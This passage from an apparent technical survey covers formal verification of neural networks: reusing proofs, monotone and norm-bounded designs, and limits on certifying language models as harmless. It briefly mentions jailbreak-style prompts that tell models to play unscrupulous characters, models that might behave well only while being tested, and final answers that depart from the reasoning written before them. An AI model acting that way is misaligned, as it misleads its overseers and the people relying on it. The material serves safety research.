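In the two-neuron network, the margin is 0.5 and the greatest length is 2, so the formula gives 0.5/2 = 0.25. This is exact, because raising the weight of $h_1$ to 1.25 makes the output reach 2.5. Ugare and colleagues have no such formula for changes to earlier layers, and most real updates change those layers.

### Templates for compressed networks

A verifier can also reuse a network's templates on compressed copies of that network. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) presents FANC, which builds templates on the original network and then adjusts each one until it also holds for the later layers of the copy. Adjusting a template takes much less time than building one. When the verifier then runs a query on the copy, it can stop at the template's layer if the values computed there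 fit inside the template.

FANC was up to 4.1 times as fast as the same zonotope verifier without templates on networks with rounded weights, with a median of 1.55. On pruned networks, which had 10 to 90 percent of their weights removed, it was up to 2.8 times as fast, with a median of 1.48. These tests used robustly trained networks, and Das and colleagues later found that templates tend to work best on such networks.

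Pruning whole neurons can also remove neurons that the old proof splits on. *MUC-G4* (2025) reuses smaller pieces of the proof, which are minimal sets of constraints that cannot all hold at once. Many of these sets involve only neurons that survive the pruning. They can guide the search on the compressed network, but the verifier still has to check each contradiction because it may not hold with the new weights.

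### What to check after an update

The quickest check is to run the new network on every old counterexample. If one still violates its property, this shows that the new network fails that property too. For properties that held before, a verifier has to bound each final case again with the new weights. If it uses templates, it has to confirm each template once on the later layers and bound the earlier layers for every query.

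Quantisation can change a network's arithmetic as well as its weights, so reusing a proof also requires checking that it covers the new arithmetic. A quantised network may round its intermediate results at every layer, and *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) points out that methods for ordinary networks aren't sound for networks that do this. IVAN's bounds for image classifiers come from linear programs over real numbers, so they cover rounded weights but not the additional rounding in a chip that computes with 8-bit integers.

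### Separately trained networks

Two training runs with the same data and architecture but different random starting weights can produce networks that behave almost identically but share hardly any weights. A proof for one can't be reused for the other, because neuron 17 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 17 in the other. Even swapping the two hidden neurons of the small example, which leaves the function unchanged, can stop a template from matching. The template that lets $h_1$ reach 2 and $h_2$ reach 0.5 is still valid, but the query that fitted it now needs those two limits swapped. IVAN's list of cases would still cover every input in a separately trained network, but there would be no reason to expect those splits to help. Ugare, Singh and Misailovic state that templates can't be transferred between two arbitrary networks.

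A proof strategy may still work across networks that have learned to solve the task in the same way. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on 151 small transformers, each trained from a different random seed. Each model takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and is trained to return the largest. The models have one layer with a single attention head and no other nonlinear components. On average, they answer correctly on 99.92 percent of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

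The aim was to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy over all those inputs. Unlike most statements proved in verification, such a bound allows a limited number of wrong answers.

The researchers first examined one model's weight matrices to work out how it finds the maximum. Its attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and then copies whatever it attends to. Measurements on the other 150 models showed the same mechanism.

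They used this knowledge to write proof strategies, each consisting of a program and a theorem. The program takes a model's weights and returns a number. The theorem states that for every model with this architecture, whatever its weights, the number is no higher than the model's true accuracy. The researchers proved each theorem once, then ran only the program on each of the 151 models, which were trained from different seeds.

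This makes the method safe even for a model that works differently inside. The program would still return a valid bound, though perhaps one close to zero. CROWN also gives valid bounds for any weights. Unlike CROWN, these strategies are built around one particular learned mechanism, so a good result on 151 seeds is evidence that training found that mechanism every time.

### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

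Gross and colleagues compared 102 strategies, measuring each proof's length by the amount of arithmetic it involves. The table gives the averages for a few of the strategies.

| Strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three distinct numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Bound pairs of numbers at a time | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
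| Same, without handling shared numbers carefully | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Simplify the attention and direct-path matrices further | $2^{21}$ | 28.3% |

The proof in the second row uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. If the model is correct whenever the inputs consist only of the maximum, the last number and one other, it is therefore also correct for mixtures of such inputs. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it can guarantee by less than five percentage points. The guaranteed accuracy varied little between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points.

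The next step down shortens the proof only 16-fold and loses 25 points. It finds the worst case for separate parts of the calculation instead of looping over three numbers at once. Like interval arithmetic, this can combine worst cases that never occur together. For example, if one part contributes $y$ and another contributes $-y$, moving the $-y$ into the first part removes the error. This regrouping accounts for the difference between the third and fourth rows, whose strategies take about the same amount of work.

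Several of the short proof strategies assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. Models for which this assumption was more accurate tended to get better bounds from proofs of the same length. In the strategy with the clearest trend, the accuracy of the assumption explained about 40 percent of the variation between seeds.

The main obstacle is error with no pattern that anyone can describe. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices that make up the attention calculation, the error in each was small. But a proof has to allow for these errors combining in the worst possible way, and the resulting limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the bound was useless. For example, a hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for 1. Gross and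 colleagues avoided this by multiplying some of the matrices out in full, which is the work a short proof is meant to save. They suspect that for many networks there is no short explanation of why the errors cancel.

More layers mean more errors to combine, so success on a one-layer model is weak evidence about larger ones. Gross and colleagues also tested 604 models trained on sequences of other lengths, but these had the same simple design and task. The researchers suggest replacing worst-case limits with estimates of typical behaviour, which would give up the guarantee.

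Later work has used compact proofs mainly to judge explanations of how a network works. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which cites further studies by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025), presents compact proofs as a test of both accuracy and simplicity, since a better explanation should give a tighter bound from a shorter proof. Even a loose bound is informative here, because it points to the parts of the network that nobody has explained. Someone who needs a guarantee for a newly trained model has to run the program on that model's weights and accept whatever bound results, unless the architecture guarantees the property for all weights.

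## Properties guaranteed by the architecture

A verifier proves a property for one set of weights, so a retrained network needs a new proof. Some designs avoid this by guaranteeing a property for every set of weights the design allows. The proof usually goes layer by layer. If each layer has the property, and feeding one such layer into another preserves it, then a network of any depth has it.

### Monotone networks

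Suppose no weight is negative and the activation function never decreases, as with the ReLU. If the inputs rise from $x$ to $x'$, the values entering the first layer's activations change by $W(x' - x)$, which has no negative entries, so none of the layer's outputs can fall. The same argument applies to every later layer, so the network is monotone in all its inputs. If the network should be monotone in only some inputs, the first-layer weights on the others can have either sign. This guarantee holds for every network that meets these conditions, whereas a check for monotonicity after training covers only the network checked.

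This design is very restrictive with ReLUs. A ReLU bends only upwards, and so does any combination of ReLUs with non-negative weights. Such a network can't compute $\min(x, 1)$, which rises and then levels off. S-shaped activations can level off, but they make training harder and force the network's output to flatten out eventually, even where the real trend keeps rising.

Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, proved that ReLUs are enough if every weight is negative or zero and the number of layers is even. For example,

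$$\min(x, 1) = 1 - \max(1 - x, 0)$$

uses two weights of −1. Raising $x$ lowers the hidden neuron, which raises the output. Four layers of this kind can approximate any monotone function. In practice they use a layer that accepts weights of either sign:

$$W^+\sigma(x) + W^-\sigma(-x) + b,$$

where $W^+$ holds the positive weights and $W^-$ the negative ones. When $x$ rises, $\sigma(-x)$ falls or stays the same, and a negative weight turns a fall into a rise. Training can therefore choose the weights freely.

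On five datasets, this design matched or beat eight other methods that guarantee monotonicity. Its accuracy at diagnosing heart disease was 94 percent, against 90 percent for the next best. The comparison includes no unconstrained neural network, so it doesn't show how much the guarantee reduces accuracy. The reduction is probably small when the real relationship is monotone, but if the assumption about that relationship is wrong, the network will make errors that training can't remove.

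### Networks whose output changes no faster than the input

For a linear layer and two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\|(Wx + b) - (Wx' + b)\| = \|W(x - x')\| \le \|W\| \, \|x - x'\|,$$

where the norm $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which $W$ stretches any vector. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. The product of the layers' norms is therefore a valid bound $L$ on the whole network's rate of change, and if every norm is at most 1, so is $L$.

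The bound turns a classifier's lead into a certified radius. Suppose the winning score leads every other by at least $m$. If the input moves a distance $r$, the list of scores moves by at most $Lr$. The most damaging move of that length lowers the winner by $Lr/\sqrt{2}$ and raises a rival by the same amount, so the label can't change as long as

$$r < \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

With $L = 1$ and a lead of 0.5, the certified radius is 0.35, and computing it takes only one run of the network. The earlier formula $m/(2L)$ gives a smaller radius because it assumes both scores can change by the full $Lr$ at once.

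A large lead guarantees a large certified radius only if $L$ is small. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary network had a lead of 10.2, which vanished within a distance of about 0.07. A norm-bounded network had a certified radius of about 0.24, and a lead of only 0.34 is enough to certify that radius.

Dividing each weight matrix by its norm would satisfy the bound, but the layers might shrink most differences and leave only small leads. Designers therefore prefer orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. One method computes the matrix exponential of $\theta - \theta^\top$, which is orthogonal for every square matrix $\theta$. For a 2×2 matrix, the result is a rotation, and training sets its angle. The library *Orthogonium* (2025) provides such layers, which run about 10 percent slower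 than ordinary convolutions on large image datasets.

The bound also rules out some functions that satisfy it. In the network for $|x|$ from the first section, both layers have norm $\sqrt{2}$, so the product is 2, although $|x|$ never changes faster than $x$. Scaling both layers down to norm 1 leaves only $|x|/2$. Brau and colleagues note that plain stacks of norm-bounded ReLU layers can't represent $|x|$ while keeping its full slope everywhere. A residual layer, which adds its input to its output, solves the problem:

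$$x - 2\max(x, 0) = -|x|.$$

Networks of such layers can approximate every single-output function that changes no faster than its input. It is an open question whether this also holds for functions with several outputs, which a classifier with many classes needs.

Standard attention doesn't fit the design. It multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, so its rate of change has no upper bound over all inputs. Researchers have built replacements whose rate of change is bounded, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

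### The cost in accuracy

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the best results so far for norm-bounded networks. The table shows the share of test images labelled correctly, and the share labelled correctly with a certified Euclidean radius of at least the stated value.

| Images | Correct | Radius 36/255 | Radius 72/255 | Radius 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
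| CIFAR-100 | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | 57.0% | 41.2% | not reported | not reported |

The CIFAR networks also trained on artificially generated images. Without those images, the best CIFAR-10 network labelled 85.0 percent correctly, while ordinary networks trained on the same photographs reach about 95 percent. On ImageNet, ordinary networks exceed 75 percent, a gap of about 20 points. Training for a larger radius lowers accuracy further. When Hu and colleagues trained the same ImageNet design for a radius of 1, it labelled 41.0 percent of images correctly, and 22.4 percent had a certificate of that size.

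These radii are small when the change is spread over the whole image. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 111/255. The norm-bounded network has certificates for 55.8 percent of images at a slightly smaller distance, whereas α,β-CROWN proved 66.0 percent robust to changes of 2/255 per pixel for a network trained to resist such changes. The Euclidean certificate also covers much larger changes to a few pixels, so neither guarantee includes the other.

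Norm-bounded networks can be certified even when they are very large. The ImageNet network has two billion parameters, over ten times as many as the largest network in the verification competition, yet each certificate still takes only one run of the network. More parameters don't always raise certified accuracy. Without generated images in the training data, quadrupling the size of the CIFAR-10 network raised its accuracy from 81.5 to 85.0 percent but lowered its certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9 to 43.3 percent. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the training set adds only about five points of certified accuracy.

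### Symmetry by shared weights

A convolution uses the same weights at every position. Take a signal $(a, b, c, d)$ that wraps around at the end, and a filter with weights $u$ and $v$. The outputs are

$$(ua + vb,\; ub + vc,\; uc + vd,\; ud + va).$$

Shifting the signal by one place shifts the outputs by one place, for any $u$ and $v$. Applying a ReLU at each position preserves this property, and summing over all positions at the end gives a result that doesn't depend on the shift. Similarly, a network that applies one function to every item in a list and adds the results gives the same output in whatever order the items appear.

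Ordinary image networks usually have only part of this symmetry. Many pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping it around, so a neuron near the edge receives different information from one in the middle. Keeping only every second output also limits the guarantee to shifts by an even number of places.

Exact symmetry can reduce accuracy when position matters. Hu and colleagues found that their network performed better with zero padding at the edges than with wrap-around padding, and suspected that the zeros helped it detect position. They then returned to wrap-around padding, which preserves lengths exactly, and added explicit position information. This improved performance further but broke the shift symmetry.

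### Two-level lattice networks

Architecture can also make properties quicker to verify without guaranteeing any in advance. A two-level lattice network computes

$$f(x) = \max_j \, \min_{i \in s_j} \, \ell_i(x),$$

where each $\ell_i$ is a linear function and each $s_j$ is a group of them. The two-neuron network used throughout can take this form, as $\max(2x_1,\ x_1 + x_2,\ x_1 - x_2,\ 0)$, with one function in each of four groups. For the output to exceed 2.5, every function in at least one group must exceed 2.5. A verifier therefore solves one small linear program per group, finds that none has a solution, and has an exact proof without a relaxation or a split.

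Lower bounds take more work to check because the output falls below a limit only if every group contains a function below it, and there are $2^{64}$ ways to pick one function from each of 64 groups of two. *Fast BATLLNN* (Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry, 2021) avoids trying them all by checking regions of the input space. With two inputs, each function crosses the limit along a straight line, and 64 lines divide a plane into at most 2,081 regions. With five inputs the maximum is about 8.3 million, so the method suits networks with few inputs.

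Their verifier was 400 to 1,900 times as fast as the general verifiers of 2021. The competition's version of these networks suggests why. The largest contains 64 linear functions of two inputs, which can be written down as 192 numbers, plus a list of groups. Ladner and colleagues explain that many tools accept only fully connected networks, so the designers stacked the separate paths into one such network. This produced the 67 million weights, most of which are zero.

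Lattice networks can represent any function that a ReLU network can, but Ferlez and colleagues do not establish how to convert an existing network or how much larger it would become. Designing a small controller as a lattice from the start is easier than converting one.

### A guarantee for almost all weights

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a weaker kind of statement about decoder-only language models, the transformers that predict a text one token at a time. These models compute a list of numbers at the prompt's last token, called a hidden state, and use it to predict the next token. The theorem states that no two prompts have the same hidden state, except under some weights that training from a random initialisation reaches with probability zero.

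The function $wx$ shows the idea. The inputs 1 and 2 give the same output only if $w = 0$, and a random real number is never exactly zero in practice. For a transformer the argument has four steps:

1. Take two different prompts and let $D(\theta)$ be the squared distance between their hidden states when the weights are $\theta$. All the operations are analytic, meaning that a power series describes them near every point, so $D$ is analytic too.
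2. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume, just as a curve in a plane has no area. Since one can choose weights by hand that separate the two prompts, $D$ isn't zero everywhere.
3. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the weights for which any pair collides still have no volume. Random initial weights avoid them with probability one.
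4. A step of gradient descent can stretch or fold the space of weights, but it flattens it almost nowhere. It therefore can't move a set of positive volume into one without volume, and the probability of a collision stays zero after any fixed number of steps.

The proof needs smooth activations. With $\max(wx, 0)$, the inputs 1 and 2 both give 0 whenever $w$ is zero or negative, which happens half the time if $w$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The proof also assumes exact real numbers, random initial weights with a continuous distribution, and step sizes between 0 and 1. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to other smooth optimisers, but notes that it does not cover clipping weights or gradients, or training in low precision. Developers of large models commonly use both clipping and low precision.

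This theorem is consistent with the earlier result that checking injectivity is hard, because that result concerns all real-valued inputs and worst-case weights, while the theorem covers a finite list of prompts and typical weights. The theorem can't certify a particular file of weights, because whoever supplies the file can create a collision by giving two tokens the same embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token).

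### Collision tests and finite precision

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions. They compared the hidden states of 100,000 prompts in six models, about five billion pairs per model, and found none. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, far above their collision threshold of one millionth. They then extended the ten prompts with the closest hidden states with every token in the vocabulary. This produced more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision.

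However, real models can't satisfy the theorem for all long prompts. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues point out in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* that transformers operate on a finite number of bits. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers in its hidden state, so at 16 bits each there are $2^{65{,}536}$ possible states. Choosing a token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so there are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than there are hidden states. The model accepts prompts of over 100,000 tokens, so some prompts must collide, meaning that they produce the same hidden state. Most possible prompts of this length are random strings, and collisions between meaningful texts may still be extremely rare.

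A theorem about almost all real-valued weights doesn't strictly cover any of the weights a computer can store, because those form a finite set, which has zero volume. The evidence for real models therefore comes mainly from the tests.

The effect of quantisation depends on what is rounded. Nikolaou and colleagues reduced the weights to 4 or 8 bits, which leaves the hidden states at higher precision, and found no collisions. Von Strauss rounded the hidden states themselves and found no collisions in the sample at 8 bits but a few at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

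Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, recovers a prompt from a model's hidden states one token at a time by finding the token that reproduces the next hidden state. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small exactly, in 28 seconds on average. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) concludes that a system that stores or transmits hidden states in effect handles a complete copy of the user's text.

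SIPIT needs the hidden state at every position. If the model is injective, the last hidden state alone determines the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering it to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also identifies computing the prompt as the difficulty. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension from hidden states to the model's next-token probabilities. Even then, two prompts can have almost identical probabilities and lead to the same reply.

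### Changing the network or its surroundings

The table shows what remains after three common changes.

| Guarantee | Fine-tuning | Quantisation | Use in a larger system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Holds if training keeps the sign rules | Holds | Holds if the other parts are monotone too |
| Bounded rate of change | Holds if training limits the norms | Needs new norms and a bound on rounding | Multiply the bounds of all the parts |
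| Symmetry | Holds while positions share weights | Holds, apart from rounding in sums | Fails if another part depends on position |
| Fast lattice verification | Verify each property again | Verify again, allowing for rounding | Needs a model of the whole system |
| Injectivity | Holds with probability one under the same assumptions | No guarantee | Fails if a later step merges states |

Monotonicity is unusually robust to rounding because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. Rounding a non-negative weight can't make it negative, and if the program always adds numbers in the same order, its computed output can't fall when an input rises. The guarantee therefore needs no extra allowance for rounding.

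A bound on the rate of change is more fragile. If rounding the weights raises each layer's norm from 1 to 1.01, the bound for 32 layers grows to 1.37 and every certified radius shrinks by about 27 percent. Rounding the values inside the network is worse, because the output then moves in small jumps, and a jump has no finite rate of change. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found inputs that break certificates even when the certifier itself is formally verified and uses exact arithmetic. His solution keeps the exact network's $L$ and separately bounds how far the program's scores can stray from the exact ones. If that is at most $E$ per score throughout the region, the certified radius becomes

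$$\frac{m - 2E}{\sqrt{2}\,L},$$

where $m$ is the lead in exact arithmetic. Fine-tuning changes $m$ as well, so each certificate needs a fresh run of the network even when $L$ stays the same.

In a larger system, the surrounding parts can weaken a bound or make it useless. The division by 0.25 in the earlier preprocessing example multiplies $L$ by 4. In a feedback loop, a controller with $L = 1$ can still drive a machine out of its safe range, because the result also depends on how the machine responds. *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers* (2022) accounts for this response in machines that follow linear equations. It divides the set of possible states into small boxes, uses the fast lattice verifier to bound the controller's output on each, and combines the results into one box that contains every state the machine can reach at the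 next step. Any change to the controller or the machine's equations requires repeating the calculation.

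## What can be proved about large language models

Restricting the signs of a network's weights can guarantee that it is monotone, but no comparable rule is known for making a language model honest or harmless. Anyone who wants such a guarantee has to prove it for a trained model. The three separate obstacles are the size of the model, the operations inside a transformer, and the lack of a formal definition of honesty or harmlessness.

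Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has about 500 times as many parameters as the largest network in the 2026 competition. But size doesn't always prevent a proof. The norm-bounded image classifier in the previous section has two billion parameters, and certifying one of its answers takes a single run.

The operations can be an obstacle even in a tiny model, because attention multiplies quantities that both vary with the input. If $x$ and $y$ each lie between −1 and 1, the tightest linear bounds on their product are

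$$xy \ge x + y - 1, \quad xy \ge -x - y - 1, \quad xy \le x - y + 1, \quad xy \le y - x + 1.$$

At $x = y = 0$ the product is 0, but these bounds allow anything from −1 to 1, which is no better than interval arithmetic. A transformer computes a great many such products, and each layer passes its errors on to the next. (For texts of unlimited length the general problem is even undecidable, but a real model accepts only a limited number of tokens.)

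Better verifiers and faster hardware could reduce both of these obstacles. They would do nothing about the third.

### An attempt to specify harmlessness

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, use a test that a verifier can apply. A classifier called Detoxify gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and a response fails if the response, or any opening part of it, scores 0.5 or more. Written as a specification for a model $f$ and a set of prompts $X$, this becomes

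$$\text{for every } x \in X, \quad D(f(x)) < 0.5,$$

where $D$ is the highest score of the response or any of its openings.

Even if a perfect verifier proved this for a model of any size, the model could still give polite instructions for poisoning a relative, because nothing in them sounds abusive. It might also be unable to quote a slur in a history lesson. Detoxify could be replaced with a language model that classifies harm more accurately, but the proof would then show only that one network classifies another's answers as harmless, and nobody has proved that its classifications are correct.

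A better judge wouldn't be enough, because $D$ takes only the response as input, and whether a response does harm depends on facts outside the text. "Take two 500-milligram tablets" is ordinary advice about paracetamol for an adult but dangerous for a toddler. Giving the judge the prompt as well helps if the prompt gives the patient's correct age.

Honesty is even harder to specify. A specification can easily require a model to add three-digit numbers correctly, but correctness doesn't establish honesty, because a model can be honest but mistaken, or give a correct answer by accident while trying to mislead. A specification of honesty would have to compare what the model asserts with what it believes, so someone would first have to define which patterns of numbers inside the network count as a belief.

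Wadhwa and colleagues accept that harmfulness has "no complete formal specification" and offer guarantees only relative to the chosen test. They point out that ordinary benchmarks rely on the same tests, so an unreliable test makes benchmark results unreliable too. That is fair, but people are likely to infer more from the word "verified" than from a benchmark score.

### Small transformers and text classifiers

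The existing guarantees cover narrower properties, and the largest models have the weakest ones.

| Model | Size | Property | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers that classify reviews | Up to three layers | The label stays the same when the numbers for one or two words change slightly | Proof for one text at a time |
| safeNLP classifiers | 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs | The label stays the same throughout a box of inputs | Proof for one box at a time |
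| Open-weight language models | 4 to 70 billion parameters | A short response to a given prompt passes a fixed test | Proved limits on the probability |
| The same language models | 4 to 70 billion parameters | The share of prompts that carry a high risk | Statistical, with 95 percent confidence |

The first row is from *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the first robustness verifier for transformers. It extended linear bounds to attention, using bounds on products like those above. Its models were shallow and classified reviews as positive or negative. The competition's vision transformers are also shallow, and the compact proofs described earlier cover models with a single attention layer.

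In the safeNLP benchmark, the verifier checks only a small classifier. It does not check the language model that turns each sentence into the classifier's 30 inputs (the sentence's embedding), so it does not have to handle attention.

It is hard to relate the box to sentences. A user who wants to know whether a chatbot is human might write "Are you a robot?" or "Is there a person there?", and the second sentence's embedding may fall outside a box around the first. Researchers call this the embedding gap. A wider box includes more rewordings, but if it is wide enough it also includes sentences that mean something else, and then the property is false. A narrow box that spans a tenth of each input's range fills only $10^{-30}$ of the space.

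### Bounds on what a model will write

BEAVER, a system by Wadhwa and colleagues, handles much larger models by running them instead of analysing their layers. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The aim is to find, for one prompt, the total probability $P$ of all responses that pass a test.

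With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{160}$ possible responses of 32 tokens, so BEAVER can't try them all. It builds a tree of partial responses and always extends the most probable one. At any moment,

$$\text{probability known to pass} \;\le\; P \;\le\; 1 - \text{probability known to fail}.$$

Suppose a prompt asks for Jane's private email address, and a response fails if it contains the address. An invented model might behave as follows:

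1. The first run gives "No" a probability of 0.7, "Jane" 0.2 and all other tokens 0.1. The limits on $P$ are still 0 and 1.
2. The second run shows that after "No" the response ends with probability 0.9. That response passes, so $P$ is at least 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.
3. The third run shows that after "Jane" the rest of the address follows with probability 0.8. (Treat it as one token.) Nothing the model adds later can undo the leak, so $P$ is at most 1 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.84.

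After three runs, we know that the model leaks the address at least 16 percent of the time. Further runs would narrow the limits on that rate. Wadhwa and colleagues proved that no other order of extending responses resolves everything above a chosen probability in fewer runs.

They tested five models on three tasks, with 300 prompts for each. The prompts combine a request with an adversarial instruction, such as to play a character without scruples. They call a prompt risky if the model fails the test with a probability above 10 percent, safe if that probability is at most 10 percent, and open if the limits don't determine which it is. The table gives the results for toxic text and insecure code.

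| Model | Toxicity: risky / safe / open | Code: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

On toxicity, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a verifier that samples responses at random, and needed fewer than a quarter of the runs. Each prompt took about two minutes. BEAVER is worse at showing that a prompt is safe, and it left 46 percent of the code results undecided. This may be partly because it saves memory by dropping the least likely tokens, which hold up to about 1 percent of the probability at each step, and counts them as unresolved. If it dropped a full 1 percent at each of 32 steps, more than a quarter of the total probability would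 stay unresolved, too much to certify any prompt as safe.

"Safe" is also a loose label, since it allows a failure rate of up to 10 percent. A service that received such a prompt a million times could produce 100,000 bad responses. The responses are short, with at most 16 tokens for the task about email addresses and 32, or roughly two dozen English words, for the others. The number of partial responses to explore grows quickly with length, and Wadhwa and colleagues leave longer responses to future work.

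Each bound applies to one prompt. Levy and Perl cite a finding that small changes in the form of a harmful request make leading models switch between refusing and complying in 5 to 20 percent of cases. To cover more than one wording, Wadhwa and colleagues drew prompts at random from a larger set and calculated how much of that set is risky. With 95 percent confidence, for every model, at least 42 percent of the prompts in the email task are risky. Their introduction extends this figure to all three tasks, but in their results the minimum is 27 percent for code and 14 percent for toxicity. The calculation covers only the set they wrote, and an attacker can use other prompts.

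BEAVER can also check whether a model's answer follows from the reasoning it writes beforehand. Wadhwa and colleagues looked at cases where the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security test. In 22 percent of these cases for one model and 49 percent for another, the final answer still had more than a 10 percent chance of failing.

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies model checking, an older technique for exploring the states a system can reach. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gives formal bounds on the probability of harmful output for a fixed prompt. According to Wadhwa and colleagues, the closest earlier method, by Nazeri and colleagues, bounds the probability of harm only from below, so it can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe.

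A certificate for one set of weights is useful only if those weights produce the answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system for proving cryptographically that a response came from the model the provider had committed to. This would expose a routing service that secretly substituted a cheaper model. The proof guarantees only the response's origin, so a harmful response can also have a valid proof.

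### Guaranteed safe AI

If harm depends on facts outside the text, a specification has to refer to the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues made this the basis of a research programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They call for three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
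- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model, or a proved limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Advocates of formal verification argue that tests can miss rare failures and that a capable system might behave well only while it is being tested. A proof covers every case within its assumptions, and other people can check it without trusting the system's developers.

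A proof can also cover a system that contains a language model without analyzing the model's weights. In the earlier cooling tower example, suppose an unverified language model proposes fan speeds for the next hour. A small program then uses the tower's equations to check that the water stays below 60°C under every weather condition the tower model allows. If the check fails, a simple backup controller takes over. The guarantee comes from the check, so it doesn't depend on the language model's size or on understanding how it works.

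Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, so its conclusion applies to the physical world only as far as the model describes that world correctly. Engineers have good equations for a cooling tower, but nobody has equations that predict what a new molecule will do in a human body or what a persuasive message will do to a million readers. Even a perfect model would need accurate data about the starting conditions. Dickson also doubts that proofs about machines can be shared like mathematical proofs, because the recipient would have to inspect the machine to know that it matches the description.

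Supporters reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete. Where knowledge is lacking, it can allow for a range of behaviour, much as a relaxation does for a neuron, and the proof holds as long as reality stays within that range. Engineers already certify aircraft using simplified models with safety margins. This answers Dickson well for systems with a limited task and a few measurable quantities, but poorly for a general assistant. A world model that allowed for everything a reader might do with an answer would include harm after almost any reply, so the verifier could approve very little.

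The UK research agency ARIA put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme based on this idea. Its intended applications include electricity grids, which engineers can already describe with equations. Success there would produce a guarantee for a particular controller, but would not bring a guarantee for a general assistant any closer.

### Proofs written by AI

Formal verification has gone further for ordinary software, because a program's environment is a computer, which people can describe exactly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, while such proofs used to take experts years. Two of the researchers, Rajashree Agrawal and Jason Gross, also worked on the compact proofs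 for small transformers.

The proofs build on existing fuzz tests, which feed a program a stream of random inputs and check whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for 239 points at which such tests enter the libraries' code, the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a memory error or a failed assertion. There are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ such inputs, so no amount of fuzzing could establish this. The proofs apply to each program running in a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. They don't rule out other bugs in the libraries.

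The kernel of the proof assistant Rocq, a small and well-tested program, checks every proof, so Claude's reliability hardly matters here. People still have to trust the model of the machine and the statement of the property. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that specifications and models are now the difficult part, as proofs become easier to produce. They write for Runtime Verification, a company that sells help with specifications and models, but the harmlessness example above supports their argument.

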